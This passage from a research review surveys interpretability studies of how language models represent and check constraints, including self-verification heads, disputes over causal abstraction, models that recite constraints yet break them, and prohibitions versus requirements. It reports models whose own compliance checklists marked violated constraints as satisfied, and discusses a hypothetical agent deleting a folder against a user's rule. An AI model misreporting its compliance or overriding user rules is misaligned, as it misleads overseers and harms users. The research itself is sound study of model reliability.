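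This counts as a check in the sense used here, since the model compares a candidate with a limit and the result changes what it writes. The researchers don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens. The "@@" result shows that a model can represent the constraint and be able to compare, yet still get the comparison wrong because a head attends to an irrelevant string. This matters for agents because long coding sessions contain many such strings.

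### A model that checks its own answers

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a case closer to an agent reviewing its own work. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, for example, the model writes out successive attempts, marks each failure with a note such as "not 28", and stops at 40 × 14 / 20 with "this works". The prompt states the target, the model generates each candidate, and its verdict determines whether it keeps searching.

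When the model had found a correct solution, 33 of its 576 attention heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. The researchers switched these heads off whenever the model was due to judge a solution, and it rejected almost all of its correct solutions. Switching off three heads in a single layer was enough. The model then kept trying new combinations indefinitely.

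This shows that the model needs those heads, but not that they do the comparing. Any method of comparison needs the target, so disabling the heads that supply it would stop the comparison wherever it happens. There is also some evidence about the verdict itself. A linear probe distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones with over 90% accuracy in most layers, and adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model output a success verdict for a failed attempt, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues give examples of this effect but no success rate. They describe the heads as a necessary component of a possibly larger circuit.

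A repeat of the experiment used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. With the corresponding heads switched off (several hundred in this model), the model usually marked a correct solution as wrong and then noticed the mistake, writing for example "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Written reasoning gave the model another chance to compare the result with the target, which an agent doesn't get if it issues a command without reasoning first.

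### Can researchers find an algorithm that isn't there?

The price-tagging study prompted a dispute about how much a high intervention accuracy proves. One difficulty is that more than one algorithm may pass the test on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, keeping them small enough to test every possible location of an intermediate result. One function was "exactly one of the two inputs is true". A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two algorithms have different intermediate results. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching one or the other to the neurons with perfect intervention accuracy, including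 at least one way for each algorithm.

The problem got worse with size. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, but it fell when a network had to learn up to four functions at once. That gives some hope for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues insist that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models must show it, and an exhaustive search of a large model is impossible.

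Another difficulty is that the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables may itself make the comparison, which the researcher would then credit to the network. DAS uses rotations, which are linear, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any restriction on the map, practically every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Intuitively, if the activations still contain the whole input, a flexible enough map can run the algorithm itself and then pick activations that lead to the required answer.

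Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible map, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights and got an intervention accuracy of 100%, even though those models can't do the task.

Makelov and colleagues raised a third criticism in 2023: a swap can activate a dormant pathway, a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use. The swap would then work without showing how the model normally behaves.

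### Replies to the objections

Wu and colleagues had already run their method on a randomly initialised network of the same size as Alpaca. Intervention accuracy reached 69%, close to the 66% expected from always giving the most common answer. It dropped to zero when they applied the same rotations to new bounds, added text or different answer words. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps similarly failed on sentences with names that hadn't occurred in training. They also found that linear maps, unlike flexible ones, became accurate only as the language model learned the task. This favours linear maps, although they admit they can't formally justify the preference.

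*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds to the dormant-pathway criticism. As Méloux and colleagues summarise it, one of its arguments is that explanations found with DAS are useful because they still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but a weaker one if the aim is to learn whether a model checks its actions in ordinary use, since a dormant pathway would by definition play no part in those checks.

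Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem. They agree that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they argue that few of these algorithms explain anything. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do with new inputs. If a model tests a price against two bounds, it should handle prices in Turkish lira the same way, but an artificial map gives no reason to expect that it will.

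Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used prompts in dollars to locate the intermediate results of the price task, then tried to predict which new prompts the model would answer correctly. For each new prompt, they copied the relevant activations into the model's runs on several prompts it was known to answer correctly. If the answers changed as expected under the algorithm, the model had probably computed the intermediate result correctly for the new prompt, so they predicted that it would answer that prompt correctly.

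On further prompts in dollars, an ordinary probe at the last token predicted the model's mistakes better than the method based on the algorithm, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and the model's own confidence reached only 0.631, while the algorithm-based method still scored 0.856. The algorithm-based method was the best predictor in 8 of the 10 altered settings across five tasks. If the algorithm existed only in the researchers' map, it would be unlikely to predict the model's mistakes in a currency they had not used to build the map.

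These objections apply less to the line-breaking result, for a different reason. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to find the directions for counts and widths, but the attention head's own weights align those directions, so the comparison doesn't depend on a map trained to produce it.

### From amounts to rules in prose

Models can also compare things that aren't amounts. Geiger and colleagues discuss a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether both pairs consist of identical objects. After rotating the network's internal activations, researchers found intermediate results that correspond to "these two objects are the same". But the network had learned only this task.

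Huang and colleagues included an instruction-following task, UnlearnHP, whose mechanism researchers only partly understand. Their method lost most of its advantage on this task. When the prompts got longer, the model's confidence predicted correct answers better than the located mechanism did, with an AUROC of 0.931 against 0.860. When the wording changed, the mechanism scored 0.772 and confidence 0.739, a difference within the margin of error.

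For the rule "never delete a file without asking me", a candidate algorithm would have at least two intermediate results, whether the next step deletes a file and whether the user has approved it. The agent should ask if the first is true and the second false. Researchers could test this with the same kind of pair as in price tagging:

| Session | Does the step delete a file? | Has the user approved it? | What the agent does |
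|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename a file | no | no | goes ahead |
| B: delete a folder | yes | yes | goes ahead |
| A, with B's result for "deletes a file" | yes | no | asks |

The agent isn't inclined to ask in either session, so the swap can't carry that inclination over. If the agent in session A asked before renaming a file after the swap, it would probably be combining the two results under the rule. A matched session without the rule would again serve as a control.

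Such an experiment would be much harder than the ones on numbers. A count and a width lie on matching curves, so one product can compare them. A rule and a command have no common scale, and the model has to recognise that `rm` or an innocent-looking script falls under "delete". The approval may also depend on several earlier messages, which raises the status-tracking problems described in the theory of plan verification. Alpaca's prompts were around 80 tokens long, and the researchers knew that the comparison could only happen after the price. But an agent might make this comparison while writing a plan, at the start of the command, or at the file name.

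The model also has to be good at the task. Wu and colleagues left out very narrow and very wide price ranges because Alpaca made too many mistakes on them. Gurnee and colleagues chose line breaking partly because it is common in training data and models do it well, and they expect such tasks to have clearer mechanisms. Searching for the comparison is much less promising when the rule is one that a user made up for a single session. A failed search wouldn't prove that the agent doesn't check its commands, because, as Wu and colleagues point out about their own method, the model might store the result in a highly non-linear form or use an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

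## Why can a model know a constraint and still break it?

Suppose the agent deletes the old folder, although it could have quoted the rule about files just before the command and a probe finds the rule in its activations at that point. There are several possible reasons why the rule didn't prevent the deletion:

- The activations encode the rule, but the information gets lost before it can affect the choice of the next token.
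- The information does affect the choice, but a stronger habit or a newer request outweighs it.
- The probe reads something that plays no part in the decision, such as the wording of the prompt.

Researchers can test these explanations by changing activations, but if they change the wrong ones, a constraint that does affect the output will seem to have no effect.

### Restating a brief while departing from it

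Models often break constraints they can recite. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints such as a budget limit or a minimum sample size. The model wrote a proposal, and over the following turns the user pressed for changes with requests like "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the objective and the constraints.

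The last of these restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and nearly all of the shortfall came from one model whose answers ran into a length limit. Yet many of the final proposals no longer respected the brief. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model restated the constraints correctly but its proposal didn't fully satisfy all of them, according to two different judge models:

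| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The rate of constraints rated "not fully satisfied" depends heavily on the judge. The category includes constraints that the proposal stretched or handled ambiguously, and under the Opus judge 91.1% of cases were of this milder kind. Human raters were stricter and found at least one outright violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure, compared with 2 of 26 written in a single turn.

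Forgetting can't explain this, because the brief stayed in the context and the conversations were short. Since the brief was still available, the restatements only show that a model could find the constraints when asked about them. What the user asked for mattered more than the number of turns. When the user just wrote "Continue." for the same number of turns, adherence was about 0.33 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. This fits the idea that a newer request outweighs the constraint. But the problem is partly a conflict between instructions, because a request to "add one more component" conflicts with a tight budget, even though the system prompt told the models to stay faithful to the brief.

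The prompts also asked the models to finish with a checklist of the constraints. A judge found 282 cases in which a proposal from one of the five commercial models departed from a constraint. The model's own checklist included the constraint in 229 of these cases, marked it as satisfied in 223, and flagged it in none. The checklists didn't flag any of the satisfied constraints either, so their verdicts didn't depend on what was in the proposal.

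### From the constraint to the decision

Li and colleagues looked inside two models for the point at which such failures occur. They used 100 everyday scenarios like the car-wash question, in which a short distance suggests walking although the car has to be there. Each scenario came in four versions:

- *Active*: the original question, with the constraint unstated
- *Removed*: a similar question to which the constraint doesn't apply
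- *Explicit*: the original question plus a sentence that states the constraint
- *Salience control*: the original question plus a neutral sentence of similar length

The neutral sentence tests whether extra text alone helps. It didn't help GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which was right in 76.5% of trials on the original questions, 69.4% with the neutral sentence, and 94.1% with the constraint stated.

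Li and colleagues then ran four tests on this model and on Qwen3-14B, using the activations at the last token of the prompt:

| Test | What it asks | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How accurately does a probe distinguish Active from Removed prompts? | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | How much does the probe's accuracy differ between the two kinds of prompt? | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
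| Routing | How closely does the probe's reading track the model's preference for the right action? (rank correlation) | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair | How far does patching from the Explicit into the Active prompt shift that preference? | +6.4 nats | −0.07 nats |

A nat is the unit that results from taking natural logarithms. The preference here is

ln(probability of the right action / probability of the tempting one)

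so each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right action by e, or about 2.7. A shift of 6.4 nats multiplies them by about 600, while a shift of −0.07 nats multiplies them by 0.93, which is practically no change. The same patch shifted Qwen3-14B by only −0.84 nats on Removed prompts. That control matters, because activations that merely carried the answer "drive" should have pushed those prompts strongly towards driving too.

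So Qwen3-14B can use the patched information, and does so selectively. But before the patch, the average odds on Active prompts already favoured the right action by about 4 to 1, so we can't tell from the average shift how many wrong answers became right.

I don't think the evidence supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the constraint but its decision-making part doesn't use it. Both models failed the routing test, which required a correlation of at least 0.30, so that test doesn't explain why the patch worked in only one of them. Adding a sentence that stated the constraint also raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy to 94.1%, so the information must be able to affect its answers. The researchers themselves note that changing several layers at once might have worked where changing one layer failed.

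The probe scores may also be inflated. The scenarios came from an earlier benchmark, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, audited 100 of its pairs of constraint-present and constraint-absent questions. Only four pairs differed by a minimal edit, and the average difference in length was 10.2 words. If the pairs used for the probes had the same flaw, a probe could partly tell the questions in each pair apart by their wording, without detecting knowledge of the constraint.

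### What a failed intervention can mean

To judge a failed patch, it helps to look at a model in which researchers know where the information has to go. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on nested brackets such as "([{}])". Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. With 20 or more bracket types, the model has to retrieve the right type, so an earlier token constrains a later one much as a rule constrains an action.

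At a closing bracket, the head in the second layer placed about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. When the researchers blocked this link, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967, from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Blocking a random link instead reduced accuracy by 0.014.

They then changed the type of the opening bracket so that the model made a mistake, and patched in activations from the intact sequence at the position where the model predicts the closing bracket. Patching before the second layer's attention step repaired none of the errors, while patching after it repaired all of them. The architecture guarantees the second result, because the later patch restores everything the prediction still depends on. The earlier patch failed because the information about the bracket's type was still at the opening bracket's position, which the patch didn't change.

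The null result in GPT-OSS-20B may have a similar cause. The model may move the constraint to the last token only after layer 20, where the patch was applied, or work it out later in its written reasoning. In either case, the patch would miss it. Patching later layers and the tokens that state the constraint would help test this.

Sharma and colleagues also tested two properties that the model might not need: how many brackets are open (the depth), and how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure (the distance). Probes partly recovered both, with correlations of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing the two main dimensions of the distance probe didn't reduce accuracy either, while removing two random dimensions lowered it by 0.197. On this evidence, the probes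 found information that the model didn't use.

A further test complicates this conclusion. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The model may therefore use these directions to find the bracket. The first removal may have come too late, because the probes read the output of the last layer, after the retrieval is over. However, part of the drop may be general damage, because this test removed at least eight of 64 dimensions, and removing eight random dimensions from the residual stream also lowered accuracy a lot.

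The model needs the type of the open bracket to do the task. A probe identified the type perfectly, but removing the probe's direction hurt performance far less than blocking the attention link did. So an agent might likewise depend on the deletion rule even if removing the direction a probe learned for it changes nothing.

Models can also have more than one route for the same information. Sharma and colleagues trained four similar models to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of them, blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and its performance collapsed only when they blocked the link in both. Testing only the second layer would have made the link look much less important in that model than it was. Large language models have dozens of layers with many attention heads each, so they have far more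 room for alternative routes.

### A strong habit and a weak constraint

The car-wash question also allows a test that needs no access to activations. *The Model Says Walk* varies the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measures how strongly seven open models prefer walking:

s(d) = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

A positive score means the model walks. The researchers did the same for trips to a coffee shop, where nothing requires a car. If the constraint decided the matter, the score for the car wash should be negative at every distance. In fact the two curves had nearly the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97:

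s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

The constraint made every model more inclined to drive, with a shift δ between −2.0 and −10.1 nats depending on the model. But in six of the seven models the tendency to choose walking for short distances was stronger, and the switch to driving came only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The mistake is that the score is positive, favouring walking, at short distances. It is reasonable for the score to change with distance, since a long distance is a second reason to drive.

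The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got the question right. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, a weak preference for walking, so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to bring the score to −1.6, which favours driving. With the same shift, a model that started at +5 would still have chosen walking. If two models give the constraint the same weight, the one with the weaker preference for walking can therefore appear to reason better.

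This is good evidence that the habit outweighs the constraint, because the constraint had a measurable effect even in the models that answered wrongly. It doesn't show where in the network the two compete. *BrainBench* (2026) gives the same explanation for brainteasers with unstated physical constraints, on which models averaged 40% accuracy, but it also tested only behaviour.

Prompting a model to think more about a constraint can make it apply the constraint where it isn't relevant. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* tests four prompts on ten models, including requests to reason step by step and to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Accuracy rose by an average of 1 to 4 percentage points on questions where the constraint applied, but fell by 42 to 48 points on questions where it didn't. With these prompts, models mentioned the prerequisite in 84% to 96% of their answers,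 whether or not it mattered, and then tended to choose the action it would require. Longer reasoning had a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 60% of the Removed questions correctly without extended reasoning and at most 4% with it, and increasing the reasoning budget further made little difference.

The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful. One of the reported accuracies is below zero, which is impossible. A single judge model also graded all the answers, which can be unreliable. In *The Model Says Walk*, when the grading instructions named the constraint, a judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the constraint was absent.

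Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore built 100 new pairs, each with two versions that typically differ by a word or two. They had people validate the pairs and used a simple program to extract the models' choices. Testing three prompts on four models gave 12 planned comparisons. Only one showed a reliable improvement in telling the two versions apart, a small one of 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other prompts did little harm. The main exception was an instruction to imagine that the most important resource was absent, which raised the share of trials in which DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints by 31 percentage points.

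Even without special prompts, the ten models in this test applied constraints that weren't there in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. They also missed constraints of the car-wash type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. So models do apply constraints where they don't belong, but the claim that longer reasoning makes them do so almost every time is much less certain.

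### The right value, beaten by a wrong one

In the car-wash question, a habit from training competes with the constraint, but other text in the prompt can also compete with it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small open models prompts that assign the word "apple" to one key and, after some filler text, "banana" to another. After more filler, the prompt asks for the first key's word. With about 50 candidate words, a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

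A model can fail here in two ways, and which is more common depends on the text between the assignment and the question. It may not enter answer mode, meaning its most likely next token isn't one of the candidate words, or it may enter answer mode and choose the wrong word. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right in only 10.7% of trials, and 65% of its errors were wrong words. With 512 tokens, almost all of its errors were wrong words. The researchers had planted the competing word 12 times in this filler to provoke such errors. When the filler was a single repeated token instead, 99% of the errors at 512 tokens were failures to enter answer mode.

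On trials in which the model chose a wrong word, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time at 256 tokens. At a middle layer it managed 8%, and at 512 tokens the last layer's figure fell to 39%. Karim and colleagues describe such errors as information that is present but not used, and they define a routing efficiency

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

where V is the right word, H the final activations and Y the word the model chooses. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one of two things reduces uncertainty about the other. If the activations determine the right word but the model's choice is unrelated to it, η is zero.

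Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain what this comparison misses. A model's choice is only the winner among all the scores it gives, and the other scores may contain the missing information. They illustrate this with a model that chooses between two answers:

| Right answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
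| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a model always answers 0, but gives 1 a higher score when 1 is the right answer. Information about the right answer reaches the output, but its effect on the scores is too small to change the model's choice. A probe on the activations could therefore be right on every error even though no information was lost on the way to the output. Villuri and colleagues found a real case in a model that always answered YES, but whose preference for YES was stronger when the conclusion was valid.

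Ravulapalli and Chadha then looked for lost information in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The prompts listed six pairs of names and tasks and asked for the task that belonged to one of the names. The researchers trained one decoder on the model's final activations and another on its scores for the candidate tasks. On 193 errors, neither decoder was reliably more accurate, so they found no sign that information was lost between the activations and the scores. The test was weak, though. Both decoders were right less than 20% of the time on these errors, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

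Karim and colleagues also tried repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question, a method they call checkpointing. With 1,024 tokens in each stretch of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can apparently do the task when a copy of the assignment is nearby. The result doesn't show that the original assignment was still in the final activations at 1,024 tokens, because each copy supplied the information again and the probe tests stopped at 512. Repeating the format alone might also have helped. The researchers designed controls that repeated irrelevant text or the wrong word, but didn't report the results of these controls.

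In one case, checkpointing barely helped. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to give the first of several values for the same key, with 2,048 tokens between them, its accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the model failing to enter answer mode. But the right word still scored lower on average than the best wrong one, so entering answer mode wouldn't have been enough.

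The paper's patching experiments give some evidence of competition inside the network. Each experiment compared a prompt with random filler, which the model got right, to a prompt whose filler contained the competing word, which it got wrong. Copying the output of certain late attention layers from the successful run into the failing one moved the scores towards the right word. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off one attention head also moved the scores towards the right word, while switching off another moved them away from it. The paper attributes part of the failure to late feedforward layers, because copying their output made the scores worse. But that output came from the successful run, so the result doesn't show that these layers cause the failure in the other run.

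### Which results separate the explanations

A probe that succeeds on a model's errors is compatible with every explanation on the list. More informative results come from measuring how the output responds to the constraint, and from interventions at more than one place:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The constraint shifts the output's probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough | A habit or request outweighs it |
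| A good decoder finds the constraint in the activations but can't recover it from the output scores | The information gets lost |
| The probe fails once the compared prompts differ only in the constraint | The probe was reading something else |
| A patch fails at one position or layer and works at another | The failed patch was at the wrong site |

*The Model Says Walk* reports the first result for the car-wash question, with a shift of at least 2 nats in all seven of its models, including GPT-OSS-20B, where patching had no effect. The coffee-shop questions differ from the car-wash ones in more than the constraint, so some of the shift may have other causes. Even so, the shift is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-OSS-20B's decision ignores the constraint. A patch at the wrong site and a strong bias toward answering "walk" together explain both findings better.

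Steering also suggests that the later layers can often use the right information if the signal is strong enough. Ravulapalli and Chadha took 271 errors made by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B and added a vector to the model's activations that pointed from the wrong answer to the right one. This corrected 241 of the errors, while a random vector of the same length corrected 21. The added vector was half as long as the activation vector, which is a large change, and the model may not use that direction without intervention. But if the later layers couldn't use the information at all, the added vector wouldn't have corrected so many more errors than the random one.

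None of these studies clearly shows information reaching the final activations and then getting lost. The third explanation remains possible wherever the compared prompts differ in wording, as they probably did in the car-wash probes.

For the deletion rule, the easiest test is to measure the odds of asking rather than deleting, with and without the rule. If adding the rule raises ln(probability of asking / probability of deleting) from −6 to −2, the rule has an effect, but something else outweighs it, perhaps a plan the agent wrote earlier or its usual way of cleaning up. If the value stays at −6, researchers would have to patch the positions of the rule, the plan and the command in turn to find out how far information about the rule got.

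## Are prohibitions harder to keep than requirements?

The deletion rule is a prohibition. Suppose the user had also given a requirement, "record every command you run in log.txt". By the time the old folder comes up, an agent that has followed both rules has dozens of log entries in its context, each an example it can copy after the next command. Following the deletion rule has left no such examples, because a session without deletions looks the same whether or not the user forbade them.

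A prohibition also puts the thing to avoid into the model's context, and models often repeat what is there. This tendency helps with a requirement such as "include INC-08453", because restating the instruction satisfies it. But if a model restates a ban on a word, it uses the banned word. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found this mistake when models had to write without a particular letter. In 46 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 failures, the model restated the rule and used the letter in doing so. In 397 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 431 failures, the model objected that the task was infeasible, and its explanation contained the letter.

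A model also has more chances to break a prohibition than a requirement. It can meet a requirement to include an incident number by mentioning it once, but it has to follow a ban on bullet points on every line. The small risk of a violation on each line adds up, so prohibitions can seem to weaken just because answers get longer.

People mostly forbid things that a model would otherwise do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed coding rules over 99% of the time when the rules matched their usual way of writing code. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against it. The paper also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y". But if most prohibitions oppose a habit and most requirements don't, a difference in compliance between them may have little to do with the word "not".

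### Forbidding the obvious answer

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies a ban on one word, which is about the simplest prohibition there is. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts to complete with a single word, such as "The capital of France is", and measured how likely the model was to give the expected word ("Paris"). A second version of each prompt banned that word, and Rana sampled 16 answers to it.

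| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The more likely the word was to begin with, the more often the ban failed. But in every probability band from 0.2 upwards, the model used the word much less often than it would have without the ban. So the ban helped on average, even though it put the word in the prompt.

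The ban's effect varied widely between prompts. Rana compared failures, in which the forbidden word was still the model's top answer, with successes, in which it wasn't. When the word had been very likely before the ban, the ban cut its probability by 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. When the word had been unlikely, the ban raised its probability in failures by an average of 0.41.

Rana warns that part of this contrast follows from how failure is defined. If a word has a probability of 0.1 without the ban, it can hardly become the model's most likely answer unless its probability rises, so almost any failure on that prompt will show an increase. A word that starts at 0.8 or more has to lose about 0.3 before another answer becomes more likely, so every success will show a large drop.

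The definition doesn't explain everything, though. In successful cases, the ban cut the word's probability by three times as much as needed, which suggests that it tended either to remove a likely word almost completely or to do little. Failures on unlikely words are also strange, because the model wouldn't normally have produced those words anyway.

To estimate how common priming is, Rana counted how often the ban raised the word's probability, which happened in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. In another 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but the model still used the word. These failures resemble the car-wash question, where the constraint had an effect but a habit outweighed it. An earlier version of the paper attributed 87.5% of failures to priming, on the grounds that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not". The corrected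 version shows that this attention pattern is slightly more common in successes (92.6%) than in failures (89.6%), so it can't be the cause of the failures.

### Where the ban takes effect

Rana then used activation patching to find the layers involved. In the run with the ban, Rana replaced the residual stream at the position where the model answers with the one from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. Patching any of the first 18 of the model's 28 layers made no difference.

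In failures, patching from about layer 20 onwards lowered the forbidden word's probability, by up to 0.15. The ban had therefore put more of the word into the stream than would otherwise have been there, which is causal evidence of priming. (The patched prompts came equally from all five bands, so they included many in which the word had been unlikely.)

In successes, patching raised the banned word's probability by no more than 0.07 before the last two layers, where the increase was 0.24 and then 0.38. The last figure equals the ban's total effect, as it always does for a patch at the final layer, so the small earlier increases are more informative. After an earlier patch, the remaining layers could still read the ban from its position in the prompt and suppress the word again. Much of the suppression therefore seems to happen at the very end of the network.

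The feedforward layers, which process each position separately, raised the forbidden word's logit, while attention in the last layers lowered it. For likely words, the last feedforward layer added 12.4 to the logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention in the same layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, these values were nearly identical for the two groups of prompts. So the ban worked partly by reducing the feedforward contribution, and it reduced it less in failures. These results come from one model giving one-word answers.

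### Concepts that stay readable while a model avoids them

Psychologists have found that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of it more. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. Another version of the ban described the animal without naming it. They then used linear probes, trained on texts with and without each of 17 concepts, to estimate from the models' activations how strongly the concept was present.

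With the indirect ban, Llama-3.1-8B's average probe score was 0.55, compared with 0.14 when the prompt didn't mention the concept and 0.77 when the prompt requested it. The other two models showed the same order. A forbidden concept is therefore still readable, but less so than a requested one, so Ramnauth and Scassellati don't claim the full white-bear effect.

The scores are averages over token positions, which may include the words of the prohibition itself, where finding the concept is nearly trivial. In the Llama model, the researchers also probed only the last token, using direct bans. In layer 3, the score was 0.39 without the concept and 0.67 with the ban, but the difference shrank in deeper layers.

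The analysis left out any output that broke the ban, so its reported rate of zero violations was guaranteed. It excluded 33 of the 408 outputs under a direct ban, leaving 375. If all 33 were violations, the models mentioned the concept 8% of the time when told not to, compared with 10% when the prompt said nothing about it. It excluded 28 outputs under the indirect ban, so describing the concept instead of naming it may have made little difference.

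Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that a banned concept "leaks" into the text, because descriptions written under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than those written with no instruction (0.284 versus 0.275 on their similarity scale). However, descriptions written under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, were closer still, at 0.299, so banning the concept moved the text away from it compared with that control.

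*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude models by having them copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". It measured activations while the models wrote the sentence, to avoid picking up their reading of the prohibition itself. Most models represented the word more strongly than the baseline even when told not to think about it, though less strongly than when told to. Some of this representation remained in the final layer of older models, where it could affect the output, but it had faded to the baseline by that layer in newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.1. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that interprets images, where "imagine" produced a stronger representation than "do not think about" for 95–99% of concepts.

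### A trace for checking, or priming?

Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to represent a forbidden concept to check its output for that concept. If so, the trace of the concept is part of how the model follows the rule. Alternatively, the trace may be priming, a side effect of naming the concept that makes a violation more likely. It could also have no effect, if attention heads carry forward some information about every earlier word and later layers don't use it.

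The readings predict different results if researchers erase the trace but leave the ban in the prompt. Violations should become more common if the model uses the trace to check its actions, become rarer if the trace primes the model to break the ban, and stay the same if the trace has no effect. None of these studies included that experiment.

Some attention heads fit the first reading. One head in the middle of the Llama model gave the concept's tokens 6.8 percentage points more of its attention when the prompt banned the concept than when the prompt asked for it. The increase over an unrelated ban was 5.3 points, but that comparison used only seven pairs. Such a head might help the model check for the concept, but attention alone doesn't show what the model does with the information. The best evidence for priming is Rana's patching result, which applies to a minority of failures.

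Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim for priming in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and measured the word's probability. They report that the word is most likely soon after the ban. But their main measure compares this with its probability after the longest filler, not with a prompt that has no ban, so any recently mentioned word might show the same pattern, forbidden or not. Several of the models, including GPT-2, also had no training in following instructions. The largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no such effect.

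Naming forbidden words did more good than harm in Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using a list of related ones. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 Italian cards. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, only 34.0% of the descriptions by Gemma 3 4B obeyed the rules of the game. When it listed them, 91.2% did. For GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, the figure rose from 24.7% to 72.2%, and with reasoning it reached 97.4%. There are many ways to describe a word, so the models always had something else to write, whereas Rana's prompts had one obvious answer.

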